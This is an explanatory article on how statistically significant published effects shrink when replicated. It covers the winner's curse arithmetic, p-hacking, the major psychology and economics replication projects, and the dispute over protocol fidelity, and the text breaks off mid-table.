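# How much published effects shrink when studies are replicated

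## Why statistically significant results overstate effects

A replication repeats an earlier study with new data. Since 2014, researchers in psychology, economics and other social sciences have organised large projects that repeat many published studies at once. The effects they find are usually smaller than the published ones, typically by roughly a third to more than half. Some of this shrinkage would occur even if everyone had worked carefully and honestly. Journals and readers pay most attention to results that pass a test of statistical significance, and estimates that pass are, on average, too large. Statisticians knew this decades before the large projects began. The problem is called the winner's curse, a term from economics for winning an auction by overestimating what the prize is worth.

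### The terms, in one experiment

An effect size measures how large a difference or relationship is. Suppose a researcher testing whether a nap improves memory picks 50 of 100 volunteers at random to nap, keeps the other 50 awake, and gives everyone the same list of words to recall. Cohen's d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread of individual scores around their average). A d of 0.5 means that nappers scored half a standard deviation higher on average. Other studies report a different effect size, the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.24.

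Another 100 volunteers would give a somewhat different d. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. With 50 people per group it is about 0.2 in units of d, and halving it takes four times as many people. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as these if naps made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which in practice means the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In the nap experiment, that is a d of about 0.39. Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result if the true effect is a given size.

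Publication bias means that significant results are more likely to be published than others, partly because journals favor them and partly because some researchers never write up disappointing results. P-hacking means trying several analyses or stopping rules and reporting only those that give a significant result. The nap researcher might drop the volunteers who slept badly, or add another 20 people and test again, and then report only the version that reached significance.

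### How the threshold inflates the estimate

An estimate is the true effect plus noise. The noise averages zero, so over many repetitions the estimates average to the true effect. But if we keep only the estimates above 1.96 standard errors, we favor studies in which noise pushed the estimate up, so the average of the estimates we keep is too high.

The size of the error follows from the normal distribution. Measure everything in standard errors and call the true effect θ. A study gives a positive significant result when its noise exceeds 1.96 − θ, and the average of all such results is

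θ + φ(1.96 − θ) / [1 − Φ(1.96 − θ)]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point and Φ is the area to the left of it. The denominator is the chance of a positive significant result, which is nearly the same as the power. The whole fraction is the inflation.

If the true effect is one standard error, a d of 0.2 in the nap experiment, the noise must exceed 0.96 standard errors for a study to reach significance, which happens about 17% of the time. In those studies the noise averages about 1.5 standard errors (the normal density at 0.96, 0.252, divided by the probability of exceeding it, 0.168). The significant estimates therefore average 2.5 standard errors, a d of 0.5. The exaggeration ratio, the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect, is 2.5. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, about 80% of studies reach significance and their noise averages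 only 0.35. Their estimates average 3.15 standard errors, for a ratio of 1.1.

If a second team repeats the study and reports its result whether or not it is significant, its estimate will on average equal the true value. The expected effect therefore falls from 2.5 to 1 in the low-powered case, a drop of 60%, and from 3.15 to 2.8 in the high-powered case, a drop of 11%. This drop is the shrinkage. The relative effect size is the replication's effect divided by the original's, here 0.4 and 0.89. The same formula gives the other rows below.

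| True effect, in standard errors | True d, 50 people per group | Power | Average significant d | Exaggeration ratio | Expected shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.13 | 10% | 0.49 | 3.7 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.50 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 52% | 0.55 | 1.4 | 28% |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.2 | 16% |
| 2.8 | 0.56 | 80% | 0.63 | 1.1 | 11% |

The true effect in the last row is more than four times that in the first, but the average significant estimate rises only from 0.49 to 0.63. A reader who sees a significant d of about 0.5 from a study of this size therefore learns little about which of these true effects produced it.

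When the true effect lies below the threshold, every positive significant estimate is too high, as the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in a blog post, *The statistical significance filter* (2011). A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse. At the 1% level, which requires 2.58 standard errors, the average significant estimate in the 17%-power case rises from 2.5 to 3.0. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bias outside academic research, on online platforms that use one set of experiments both to pick the best version of a product and to estimate how much better it is.

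This overstatement is an example of regression to the mean: when someone selects a noisy measurement for being extreme, a second measurement tends to be less extreme. Francis Galton described the phenomenon in 1886, and it holds for heights and test scores as well as for experiments. Significant results therefore overstate effects even without publication bias. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (Vu, 2022) simulated a drug with a true effect of 2.5 standard errors. The average published estimate was 2.50 when journals published everything, 2.99 when they published only significant results, and 1.87 when they favoured insignificant results five to one. But the average *significant* estimate was 2.99 in all three cases, and replications of those results averaged 2.50. Readers who pick out significant results introduce the same selection themselves, even if journals have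 not. Publication bias matters because it leaves readers with few other results to consider.

Inflated estimates also lead researchers to make follow-up studies too small. In Vu's simulation, replications had samples large enough to detect the original estimate with 90% power, but only 77% succeeded. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, describes a much worse case, in which a team sees a 35% reduction in risk in a small trial and concludes that 500 patients are enough for the next one. If the true reduction is 8%, the second trial will probably find no significant effect, and observers will say that the result failed to replicate.

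### From 1978 to 2014

Lane and Dunlap (1978), in the *British Journal of Mathematical and Statistical Psychology*, studied how the overestimate depends on sample size, the true difference and the significance level. They found it to be quite large at the usual 5% and 1% levels. They also tested ω², a measure of the share of variation that a treatment explains, and found that its published value would depend much more on the significance level than on the true ω². They concluded that estimating effect sizes was impractical unless journals stopped using significance as a criterion for publication. In *Why the Published Literature Contains Overestimates of Effect Sizes*, Lane later illustrated the problem with two investigators who study effects of the same true size, 0.75 standard deviations, with 50% power and samples of 15. One draws a sample in which the effect looks somewhat larger than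 it is and gets a publishable result, while the other draws one in which it looks smaller and has nothing to publish.

Thirty years later, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis applied the argument to medicine. *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated* (Ioannidis, 2008) is about how large true associations are, rather than whether findings are true. Inflation requires both a threshold for claiming a discovery and a study with too little power to cross it reliably. Ioannidis simulated studies of an exposure with a true odds ratio of 1.25 (the odds of exposure among patients divided by the odds among healthy controls, so 1 means no association). Among the studies that reached significance, the median odds ratio was 1.29 with 1,000 people per group, 1.60 with 250 and 2.73 with 50.

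Ioannidis also collected evidence of early effects that later shrank in genetics, ecology and clinical trials that investigators stopped early because the results looked good. One case was a set of 70 genes used to predict the course of breast cancer. The first study reported almost perfect sensitivity and specificity. In a later group of 307 women, the sensitivity was 90% and the specificity 40%, so the genes had some predictive value, but far less than the first study had suggested. There are exceptions, such as random measurement error, which can make an association look weaker than it is. But this error also lowers a study's power, which inflates the estimates that still reach significance.

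Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, showed how researchers could apply the older point to a particular study. They acknowledged that the idea was not new, citing Lane and Dunlap. In their method, researchers assume a true effect based on outside evidence, imagine repeating the study many times with the same design, and calculate three quantities: the power; the type S (sign) error rate, which is the share of significant results that point in the wrong direction; and the exaggeration ratio, also called the expected type M (magnitude) error.

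Gelman and Carlin's most extreme examples come from very noisy studies. Durante, Arsena and Griskevicius reported in 2013 that women's voting preferences before the 2012 US presidential election differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. Those figures imply a standard error of 8.1 points, so a difference had to be at least about 16 points to be significant. Polls had shown support for Barack Obama moving by only 7 points over the whole campaign, and Gelman and Carlin thought the true difference between phases could plausibly be 2 points at most. If it was 2 points, the study had 6% power, and a significant result would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and overstate the true difference by a factor of 9.7 on average.

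For a given significance level, noisier estimates exaggerate effects more. An effect that shows up in a small, noisy study therefore need not be strong, as Gelman explained in a later post, *The “What does not kill my statistical significance makes it stronger” fallacy* (2017).

The factor of 9.7 depends heavily on the assumed true difference of 2 points. If the true difference were 17 points, the ratio would be about 1.3. The exaggeration ratio is also an average over many hypothetical studies, so dividing one published estimate by it does not give a corrected estimate. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (Lakens, Toffalini, Altoè and others, 2026) recommends that researchers instead report the critical effect size, which is the smallest effect that could have reached significance, or an estimate adjusted for bias. Replying to an earlier post by Lakens, *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical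 tool”* (2025), Gelman still recommended Type S and Type M calculations for regular use. Both sides accept that selecting for significance inflates estimates, but they disagree about which number is most useful to report.

### Three sources of inflation

Even when the effect is real and each study reports one honest analysis, selecting for statistical significance can greatly exaggerate effects if power is low. Psychology as a whole shows signs of this. Sample size and effect size should be unrelated, but Anton Kühberger and colleagues found that studies with fewer participants reported larger effects, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Kühberger's team rejected the innocent explanation that researchers use small samples when they expect large effects.

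P-hacking inflates effects further. Ioannidis took one simulated dataset of 250 people, in which the plain analysis gave an odds ratio of 2.10, and varied the analysis slightly by adjusting for variables that were pure noise, excluding up to 10% of participants, and reclassifying five doubtful observations. The odds ratio ranged from 1.48 to 2.88. A researcher free to choose among such analyses can report something near the top of the range without inventing any data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-positive psychology*, showed with simulations and two experiments how easily such flexibility makes a result significant. P-hacking can produce a significant result in most studies even when there is no effect. Without it, a researcher would need about 20 studies to get one significant result, and about 40 to get one in the predicted direction, as Replication Index's *Smart P-Hackers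 Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021) notes.

Some significant results come from treatments that have no effect. About 2.5% of honest studies of a useless treatment give a positive significant result, and those results average 2.3 standard errors, a d of 0.47 in the nap experiment. That is similar to the published estimates of real effects in the table, but replications average zero, so the expected shrinkage is 100%. How often this happens depends on what a field chooses to test. If 90% of the treatments it tries do nothing and the other 10% have true effects of 2.8 standard errors, about 22% of its positive significant results are false, and effects shrink by about 26% on average. The average would be nearly the same, 28%, in a field where every effect is real but the power is only 52%. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*,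 an analysis in the journal *eLife*, identifies the share of tested effects that are real (the base rate) as the main influence on how often results replicate, ahead of p-hacking and similar practices.

### When a replication measures the curse

The gap between an original result and its replication equals the winner's curse, on average, only if both studies estimate the same true effect and selection affects only the original. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, build a statistical model on these assumptions. The first assumption requires the same procedure and a new sample from the same population. A direct replication tries to approximate this by repeating the conditions thought sufficient to produce the earlier result. But true effects can vary across populations, settings or procedures, which researchers call heterogeneity. If naps help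 students more than pensioners, repeating a study of students with pensioners will produce a smaller effect on average, even without selection for significance.

The second assumption fails if replications are published only when they debunk the original. Published replications would then skew toward low estimates, and the gap would overstate the winner's curse. Andrews and Kasy consider the assumption plausible for systematic projects such as the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 replications in psychology.

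Andrews and Kasy show that when both assumptions hold and the two studies are the same size, the strength of selection can be worked out from the pairs of results. Without selection, an original result of 3 standard errors followed by a replication result of 1 should be as common as an original of 1 followed by a replication of 3. If the first pattern is ten times as common, a result of 3 was ten times as likely to be published as a result of 1. P-hacking fits the same model if researchers run many independent analyses and submit only the significant ones. Other kinds of manipulation need a more general model, in which the chance of publication also depends on the true effect.

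All of this concerns averages over many pairs of studies. A single replication is also noisy. If the true effect is one standard error, about 16% of repeats of the nap experiment at the same size would show naps *harming* memory.

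## The first large replication projects, 2014 to 2018

Running the same study in many places and pooling the results reduces the noise of a single replication. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, did this for 13 psychological effects in the Many Labs 1 project. Four more large projects had reported by the end of 2018. In two of the five, the organisers picked the effects by hand. The other three drew their studies from particular journals and years under set rules, so only those three can be used to estimate how much a body of published effects shrinks.

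### Many Labs 1: a hand-picked set

Klein and colleagues chose 12 studies containing 13 effects. Each study had to be short, work in a web browser and, with one exception, compare two conditions. They also wanted a mix of topics, old and recent work, and well-established and little-tested effects. Research groups collected 36 samples, 25 of them in the United States, and aimed for at least 80 people in each. The 6,344 participants did all the studies in one sitting, in random order except for one that always came last.

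Ten of the 13 effects replicated, and some were larger than in the original studies. A 1941 survey found that people were more likely to say no to "allowing" speeches against democracy than to say yes to "forbidding" them. That effect grew from a d of 0.65 to 1.96. Anchoring, in which a number that is clearly too high or too low pulls people's estimates toward it, grew from 0.93 to between 1.17 and 2.42, depending on the question. This comparison is only approximate because the original experiment had a different design.

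Three effects nearly or completely vanished. In the original studies, imagining a conversation with a Muslim stranger made British students much more willing to meet Muslims (d = 0.86), but the pooled replications gave 0.13. Klein and colleagues called this weak support, and in one place counted it as an eleventh success. Seeing an American flag originally made people's political views more conservative (0.50, but 0.03 in the replications), and seeing a faint picture of banknotes made them more approving of the existing social system (0.80, but −0.02 in the replications).

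The original estimates of these three effects were barely significant. The flag study's d of 0.50 had a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) of 0.01 to 0.99. This implies a standard error of about 0.25, so an estimate below about 0.49 would not have been significant. If the true effect of seeing a flag were 0.1, the study could have reached significance only by overstating it about fivefold. But imprecise estimates don't always shrink much in replication. In another of the 13 studies, people who imagined seeing a rare roll of the dice guessed that the player had been rolling for longer. The original interval was about as wide, from 0.16 to 1.21, yet the effect fell only from 0.69 to 0.61.

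Klein and colleagues could calculate an original effect size for 12 of the 13 effects. Eight of those shrank and four grew, and the median relative effect size is about 0.87. Neither that figure nor the 77% replication rate can be generalised to published effects in psychology, because the project tested what Klein and colleagues called a small, non-random sample of studies. Some of the 13 effects were well known to be robust before the project began. An effect becomes a classic partly by surviving repeated tests, so a list of classics leaves out many of the results that would have shrunk. The organisers also included less-tested effects, and the success rate depends on how many they chose. If they had replaced the flag, banknote and imagined-contact studies with three more classics, the rate could easily have been 13 out of 13. Recruiting more participants makes the estimate for each effect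 more precise, but it doesn't make the sample of effects more representative.

### One hundred psychology studies from 2008

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) replicated many studies once each. The project had 270 contributing authors and took its studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals: *Psychological Science*, which covers the whole field; the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* (JPSP); and the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Learning, Memory, and Cognition* (JEP:LMC), which publishes cognitive psychology.

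To limit cherry-picking, the coordinators first offered teams only the first 20 articles from each journal. They released more in batches of ten when the remaining articles became hard to match with teams. Teams took on 111 of the 158 articles offered and finished 100 replications in time. By default, a team repeated the last experiment in the article and tested one key result. The sample was therefore systematic, though not strictly random. Many of the articles that nobody chose needed special participants or equipment, such as macaques, people with autism or brain scanners.

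Each team asked the original authors for their materials, sent them the plan for comment, and registered the protocol publicly before collecting data. Registration prevented most opportunities for p-hacking, and the project reported every completed replication whatever its result. Teams chose samples large enough to give an average power of 92% if the original effect size was correct.

Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have been significant, but only 35 were. The mean effect size fell from an r of 0.403 to 0.197, a relative effect size of 0.49. The original effect was larger in 82 of the 99 pairs that the project could compare. Without selection, it should have been larger in about half of them.

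Other measures of success gave different rates. Each replication's 95% confidence interval was checked against the original effect and included it in 47% of cases, while the replication teams judged that 39% of the results had replicated. When the collaboration pooled each original with its replication, 68% of the combined effects were significant, but any inflation in the original also inflates the combined effect. The p-values of the failed replications were spread widely instead of clustering just above 0.05, which suggests that low power was not the only reason for the failures.

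The collaboration broke the results down by journal and field. The last two columns below follow from its averages.

| Journal and field | Replicated | Mean original r | Mean replication r | Fall in r | Relative effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPSP, social | 7 of 31 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| *Psychological Science*, social | 7 of 24 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| *Psychological Science*, cognitive | 8 of 15 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
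| JEP:LMC, cognitive | 13 of 27 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Cognitive effects replicated twice as often as social ones, 50% against 25%, probably partly because cognitive psychologists more often test the same person under several conditions, which gives more precise estimates from few people. But r fell by about 0.2 in every row. The effects in JPSP were the smallest originally, so this fall removed three-quarters of their size, while the effects in JEP:LMC lost less than half. Social effects in *Psychological Science* kept about as much of their original size as cognitive effects did. In these data, the evidence that social effects shrink proportionally more than cognitive ones therefore comes from about 30 studies in one journal, JPSP.

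Studies with stronger original evidence replicated more often. The rank correlation between the original p-value and replication success was −0.33, meaning that lower p-values tended to go with success. Of the 32 studies with an original p-value below 0.001, 20 replicated, compared with 2 of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04. More surprising results replicated less often (a correlation of −0.24). Interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, replicated in 8 of 37 cases, compared with 23 of 49 for simpler effects. The experience and expertise of the teams were only weakly correlated with success (−0.07 for the original team and −0.10 for the replication team).

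The original p-value was a much poorer guide to how much an effect would shrink, with a correlation of only −0.06 with the difference between the original and replication effect sizes. An effect with strong original evidence can lose much of its size and still be significant. The original effect size was a better predictor (correlation 0.28), with larger effects shrinking more, as expected from regression to the mean.

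These patterns fit selection for significance, which the Open Science Collaboration considered a plausible explanation. It accepted that unnoticed differences in samples or procedures could also have changed some effects. It also wrote that, with only one replication per study, the project had not established whether any of the 100 effects was true or false.

### Economics, then *Nature* and *Science*

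Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, applied the method to a second discipline. They searched the 2011 to 2014 issues of the *American Economic Review* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* for laboratory experiments that compared separate groups of participants. They left out a few articles, including two about interactions, and replicated all 18 that remained. From each they took the significant result that the original authors had emphasised most. If several results were equally central, they chose by a fixed series of tie-breaks, the last of which was a random draw.

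Their rule for sample size shows how these projects used the original result. To have 90% power at the 5% level, a study needs a true effect of about 3.24 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 1.28 so that noise pulls the estimate below it only 10% of the time. If the original result was z standard errors from zero, then

replication sample = original sample × (3.242 / z)²

A replication needs to be 2.7 times as large as the original study if the original result was barely significant (z = 1.96), but about two-thirds as large if z was 4.

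Eleven of the 18 experiments replicated (61%), compared with about 17 expected from the average power of 92%. The mean r fell from 0.474 to 0.279, which is 59% of the original value. The mean relative effect size, which averages the 18 separate ratios, was 65.9%. This is the better summary here because it compares each replication with its own original. Some of the r values were calculated from individual participants and others from session averages, which vary less and so produce a larger r for the same behaviour.

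Economics did better than psychology on every measure Camerer and colleagues compared. They suggested that this might be partly because economists customarily pay participants according to their choices, do not deceive them, and publish full instructions. They also warned against reading much into the comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the 61% success rate runs from 36% to 86%, so its lower end matches the rate in psychology. The psychology project also included interaction effects, which replicated badly.

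Both projects planned their sample sizes as if the original effect sizes were accurate, so any inflation in the originals left the replications too small. A replication with 90% power to detect the original effect has about 68% power if the true effect is three-quarters as large, and about 37% if it is half as large. Some of the failed replications could therefore have missed real effects.

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), replicated 21 experiments that the two journals had published between 2010 and 2015. They included every experiment that compared treatments, reported a significant effect, used students or other easily recruited adults, and needed only an ordinary laboratory or an online survey. This excluded field experiments, brain-scan studies and studies of children, as well as one study that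 used mice and one that used human tears. When an article contained several studies, they normally replicated the first with a significant treatment effect. Both earlier projects had favored the last study, and Camerer and colleagues worried that if this became standard, researchers would start putting their most reliable study last.

They collected data in two stages:

1. The first sample was large enough to give 90% power to detect an effect 75% as large as the original. If the result was significant and in the original direction, the team stopped.
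2. Otherwise the team recruited more people, until the combined sample had 90% power to detect an effect half as large as the original. It then tested the combined data.

The 50% figure came from the average shrinkage in the Open Science Collaboration's project. Planning for an effect half as large requires about four times as many people, and replications that went to the second stage were on average about six times the size of the originals. The second stage helped with a study of memory by Duncan and colleagues, which missed significance at the first stage but replicated at the second, with a smaller effect than in the original. Testing twice adds a second chance of a false positive, but in simulations the total risk was only 4.2%. Stopping after a significant first stage again selects for significance, which inflates the estimated effect. The inflation is small when power is this high,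 about 6% if the true effect is three-quarters of the original, though it is larger for weaker effects.

Thirteen of the 21 experiments replicated (62%), almost the same share as in economics, although the samples were much larger. In a check that used the same kind of statistical test for all 21 studies, the mean r fell from 0.473 to 0.252 and the mean relative effect size was 45.7%. Camerer and colleagues called these figures almost identical to their main results. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), a summary for general readers, reported a fall of about 50%.

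For a single study, the choice of test can matter more. One of the 21 examined whether communication helps groups manage a shared resource. Its relative effect size was 0.55 with the original study's test, which uses only the ranking of the groups' earnings, and 0.40 with a test that uses the earnings themselves. The choice of which result to repeat also matters. Shah and colleagues had published five studies of how scarcity affects decisions. When the replication of the first failed, they repeated all five themselves. The first failed again, but the finding they considered most important, that scarcity leads people to borrow too much, held up.

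### Many Labs 2 and the five projects together

In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) returned to hand-picked effects, with a longer and more varied list. They invited nominations, received more than 100, and favored short, simple, widely cited studies that could run in a web browser. They deliberately included some effects that researchers expected to vary between populations. They dropped one candidate after its original authors objected and three more to save time, which left 28. Peer reviewers approved the protocols before data collection.

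The project collected 125 samples, with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. As in Many Labs 1, the organisers did not base the sample sizes on the original effects. Each laboratory agreed to test at least 80 people, and more if it could. To keep sessions to half an hour, the organisers tested only about half of the effects in each sample, which still left roughly 7,000 people per effect.

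Fifteen of the 28 effects (54%) replicated at the usual 5% significance level. The median effect size (d) fell from 0.60 to 0.15, a quarter of its original size. Twenty-one effects were smaller than the originals and seven were larger. Nine of the 28 were in the opposite direction.

With 7,000 people in two equal groups, a d of only about 0.05 is significant, so an effect could count as a success in this project after losing more than 90% of its original size. For this reason, Klein and colleagues also reported results at a much stricter threshold of p < 0.0001, which 14 of the 28 effects passed. Researchers who compare the projects don't always use the same count. *Predicting replicability*, an analysis of forecasts made about four of the projects, uses the stricter threshold for Many Labs 2 and the 5% level for the other three.

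The two Many Labs projects used much the same method, but the success rate fell from 77% in the first to 54% in the second, and effects typically shrank far more in the second. The most obvious difference between the projects is which effects they tested. Neither rate describes psychology as a whole. The three systematic samples are better guides, although they cover only a few prestigious journals and mostly studies that were cheap to repeat.

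The last column of the table mixes several kinds of average, because the projects reported their results differently.

| Project | Original studies | Selection | Planned sample size | Replicated at 5% level | Original and replication effect | Relative effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many Labs 1, Klein and colleagues (2014) | 13 psychology effects | Hand-picked | At least 80 people in each of 36 samples | 10 of 13 (77%) | No overall average | 0.87 (median of 12 ratios) |
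| Open Science Collaboration (2015) | 100 studies, three psychology journals | Systematic | 92% average power for the original effect | 35 of 97 (36%) | Mean r 0.403, then 0.197 | 0.49 (ratio of means) |
| Camerer and colleagues (2016) | 18 experiments, two economics journals | Systematic | At least 90% power for the original effect | 11 of 18 (61%) | Mean r 0.474, then 0.279 | 0.66 (mean of ratios) |
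| Camerer and colleagues (2018) | 21 experiments, *Nature* and *Science* | Systematic | 90% power for 75% of the original effect, then for 50% | 13 of 21 (62%) | Mean r 0.473, then 0.252 | 0.46 (mean of ratios) |
| Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues (2018) | 28 psychology effects | Hand-picked | At least 80 people in each of about 60 samples per effect | 15 of 28 (54%) | Median d 0.60, then 0.15 | 0.25 (ratio of medians) |

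## The dispute over what the shrinkage measures

The Open Science Collaboration's 36% success rate is consistent with all the original effects being real but smaller than published, so it doesn't prove that most of the findings were false. If a true effect were half its published size (about 1.68 standard errors instead of 3.37), a replication's power would fall from 92% to 39%. If this were true of all 97 effects, about 38 replications would have succeeded, close to the 35 that did.

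A much bleaker assumption gives the same 36% rate. If 37% of the original effects were real and exactly as large as published, and the other 63% were zero, the real effects would replicate 92% of the time and the others 2.5% of the time.

The spread of the results rules out uniform halving. If every true effect were half the published one, a replication would exceed its original only when noise added more than 1.68 standard errors, or about 5 times in 99. In the project, 17 of 99 replications were at least as large as the originals. The bleak assumption that many of the effects were zero predicts about 18, but only if the winner's curse did not inflate the real effects at all, which is implausible for studies of ordinary power. The original findings were probably a mixture of zero effects, inflated effects and a few accurate ones. Since 2016 researchers have argued about the proportions,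 and about whether the replications themselves caused some of the shrinkage.

### Poor copies and changed settings

In *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued that many of the replications differed too much from the originals to count as evidence against them. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Another original study tested the wording of a charity appeal mailed to Koreans. Its replicators sent 771,408 emails to people all over the world, and almost nobody responded to any version.

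To estimate how often such differences would make a replication of a true effect fail, Gilbert and colleagues used data from Many Labs 1, in which dozens of laboratories had tested the same effects. They treated each laboratory's result as an original and found that 65.5% of the other laboratories' estimates fell inside its 95% confidence interval. By that standard, more than 34 of 100 replications should fail even if every original effect is true, which makes the observed success rate of 47% much less alarming. They also found that replications succeeded 59.7% of the time when the original authors had endorsed the protocol, and 15.4% of the time when they had not.

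Forty-four members of the collaboration replied in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016). They first corrected Gilbert and colleagues' claim that sampling error alone would put 5% of replications outside the original study's confidence interval. That is true only if the replication has no sampling error of its own. For two studies of equal size, the difference between the estimates has a standard error √2 times that of either estimate, so the second estimate falls inside the first interval only 83% of the time. With the project's real sample sizes, the collaboration had expected 78.5% on its own version of this measure and observed 47.4%.

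Their more important objection was that random differences between laboratories scatter results in both directions but don't halve the average effect. When laboratories in Many Labs 1 disagreed, the second estimate was too large about as often as it was too small. In the 2015 project, 83% of the replications found smaller effects than the originals. The confidence-interval measure obscures this pattern because it counts a replication as a failure whether the effect triples or vanishes. Lakens (2016) called the resulting number "basically impossible to interpret".

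Gilbert and colleagues also calculated that Many Labs 1 would have reported a success rate of only 34%, instead of 85%, if it had replicated each study once. That figure has the same defect, since several effects in Many Labs 1 were well above their original intervals.

*A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, by Gilbert, King and colleagues, suggested that differences between studies usually weaken effects. If so, these differences could still explain the fall. This is plausible, because researchers tend to fit a procedure to the people they study, so a change is more likely to spoil it than improve it. Their best example is a study in which white Stanford students watched a video of other Stanford students discussing admissions. When one speaker made offensive remarks about affirmative action, viewers looked longer at a Black student if they believed he could hear the remarks.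 The replicators showed the same English-language video to students in Amsterdam, and the effect did not appear. They then tried a version without the references to Stanford at a small college in Massachusetts, and came close to the original result (p = 0.078 for the main prediction). The project counted only the Amsterdam result.

The evidence from endorsements is harder to interpret. In the unendorsed group, 18 original authors had not responded and 11 had raised concerns. Both sides acknowledged that authors who privately doubted a finding may also have been slower to approve an attempt to repeat it. Anderson and colleagues noted that ratings of how closely each replication matched its original were almost unrelated to success (r = 0.015). But the replicators had made those ratings themselves, and had rated the honeymoon study "extremely similar" to the one about military service.

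To settle the matter, Anderson and colleagues proposed revising the disputed protocols until experts approved them, then running the studies again. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) did this for 10 of the 11 studies whose original authors had expressed concerns in advance. Reviewers approved the new protocols before data collection. Several laboratories then ran both the new version and the 2015 version of each study, with a median total of about 1,280 participants per study. If bad protocols had caused the failures, the new versions should have produced effects closer to the original sizes.

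Revising the protocols barely changed the effect sizes. The median r was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Pooling the original studies with all the replications gave a median of 0.07, and none of the ten pooled effects exceeded 0.15. This is strong evidence against bad protocols as the main cause of the failures to replicate, because these ten studies were the ones where that explanation had looked most promising. It doesn't show that every other replication was faithful, and even an approved protocol can miss a feature of the original setting that nobody recorded.

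Multi-laboratory projects give a broader measure of how much settings matter. In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues found that results varied more with the effect under study than with the sample or setting. Changing the order of the tasks or testing people online instead of in a laboratory made very little difference. Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies gave much the same results as others. Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, examined 68 effects from 13 such projects and found no significant heterogeneity in 48. The projects had only 43% power on average to detect a small amount of heterogeneity, but they would usually have detected a medium or large amount.

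Olsson-Collentine and colleagues also found that larger effects varied more, a pattern Anderson and colleagues had noticed in Many Labs 1. This weakens the 65.5% benchmark, which applies the variation of large, robust effects to small, doubtful ones. But it limits the reassurance too, because an effect close to zero in every laboratory has little room to vary, so uniform failure can't show whether the original laboratory had something the others lacked. All the laboratories in such a project also follow nearly the same protocol, so their agreement is weak evidence of what would happen if the protocol changed.

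### How much selection explains

Andrews and Kasy applied their method to the economics and psychology projects, inferring selective publication from asymmetries between original and replication results. They adjusted for differences in sample size between each original study and its replication, and assumed that the true effects followed a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that can be skewed or nearly bell-shaped. They also allowed the chance of publication to jump at the usual significance thresholds.

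In the economics project, insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to appear as significant ones. This figure reflects both publication and the replicators' choices, because Camerer and colleagues deliberately picked a significant headline result from each paper. In psychology, significant results were over a hundred times as likely to be published as results with a p-value above 0.10, and nearly five times as likely as those with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. Andrews and Kasy repeated the psychology analysis using only replications whose protocols the original authors had approved. They estimated somewhat weaker but roughly similar selection, so disputed protocols do not seem to have produced the pattern.

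A second method uses only the original studies. If studies of all sizes look for similar effects, estimates from imprecise studies should have the same average as those from precise ones, but with more scatter. When the insignificant results are missing from the imprecise studies, selection is the likely reason. By this method, significant results were about 26 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones in economics, and about 60 times as likely in psychology. The method needs a stronger assumption than the first, that researchers don't choose their sample sizes to suit the effects they expect, so the rough agreement between the two methods is encouraging.

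After each original estimate was corrected for this selection, far fewer confidence intervals excluded zero. The number fell from 16 of 18 to 6 in economics, and from 62 of 73 to 28 in psychology. The corrected estimates matched the replications fairly well in economics. In psychology, they matched fairly well for results near the threshold but less well for those with strong original evidence, which this kind of correction barely changes.

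Vu's drug simulation showed that suppressing insignificant results does not change the average size of the significant ones. The projects mostly replicated significant results, so even a hundredfold preference for such results does not by itself explain how much the effects shrank. The expected shrinkage also depends on the effects that researchers in each field test.

*Why Are Replication Rates So Low?* (Vu, 2023) predicts replication results using only the original studies. Vu estimated the distribution of true effects and standard errors from those studies, simulated a million new ones, and selected which were published based on their significance. He then simulated replications of the published studies, setting sample sizes by each replication project's rule. The model assumes no p-hacking and no heterogeneity, so it predicts what would have happened if the original studies were honest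 and the replications copied them exactly.

| Project | Replication rate, predicted and observed | Relative effect size, predicted and observed | Share of shrinkage predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 60%, 61% | 0.70, 0.66 | 88% |
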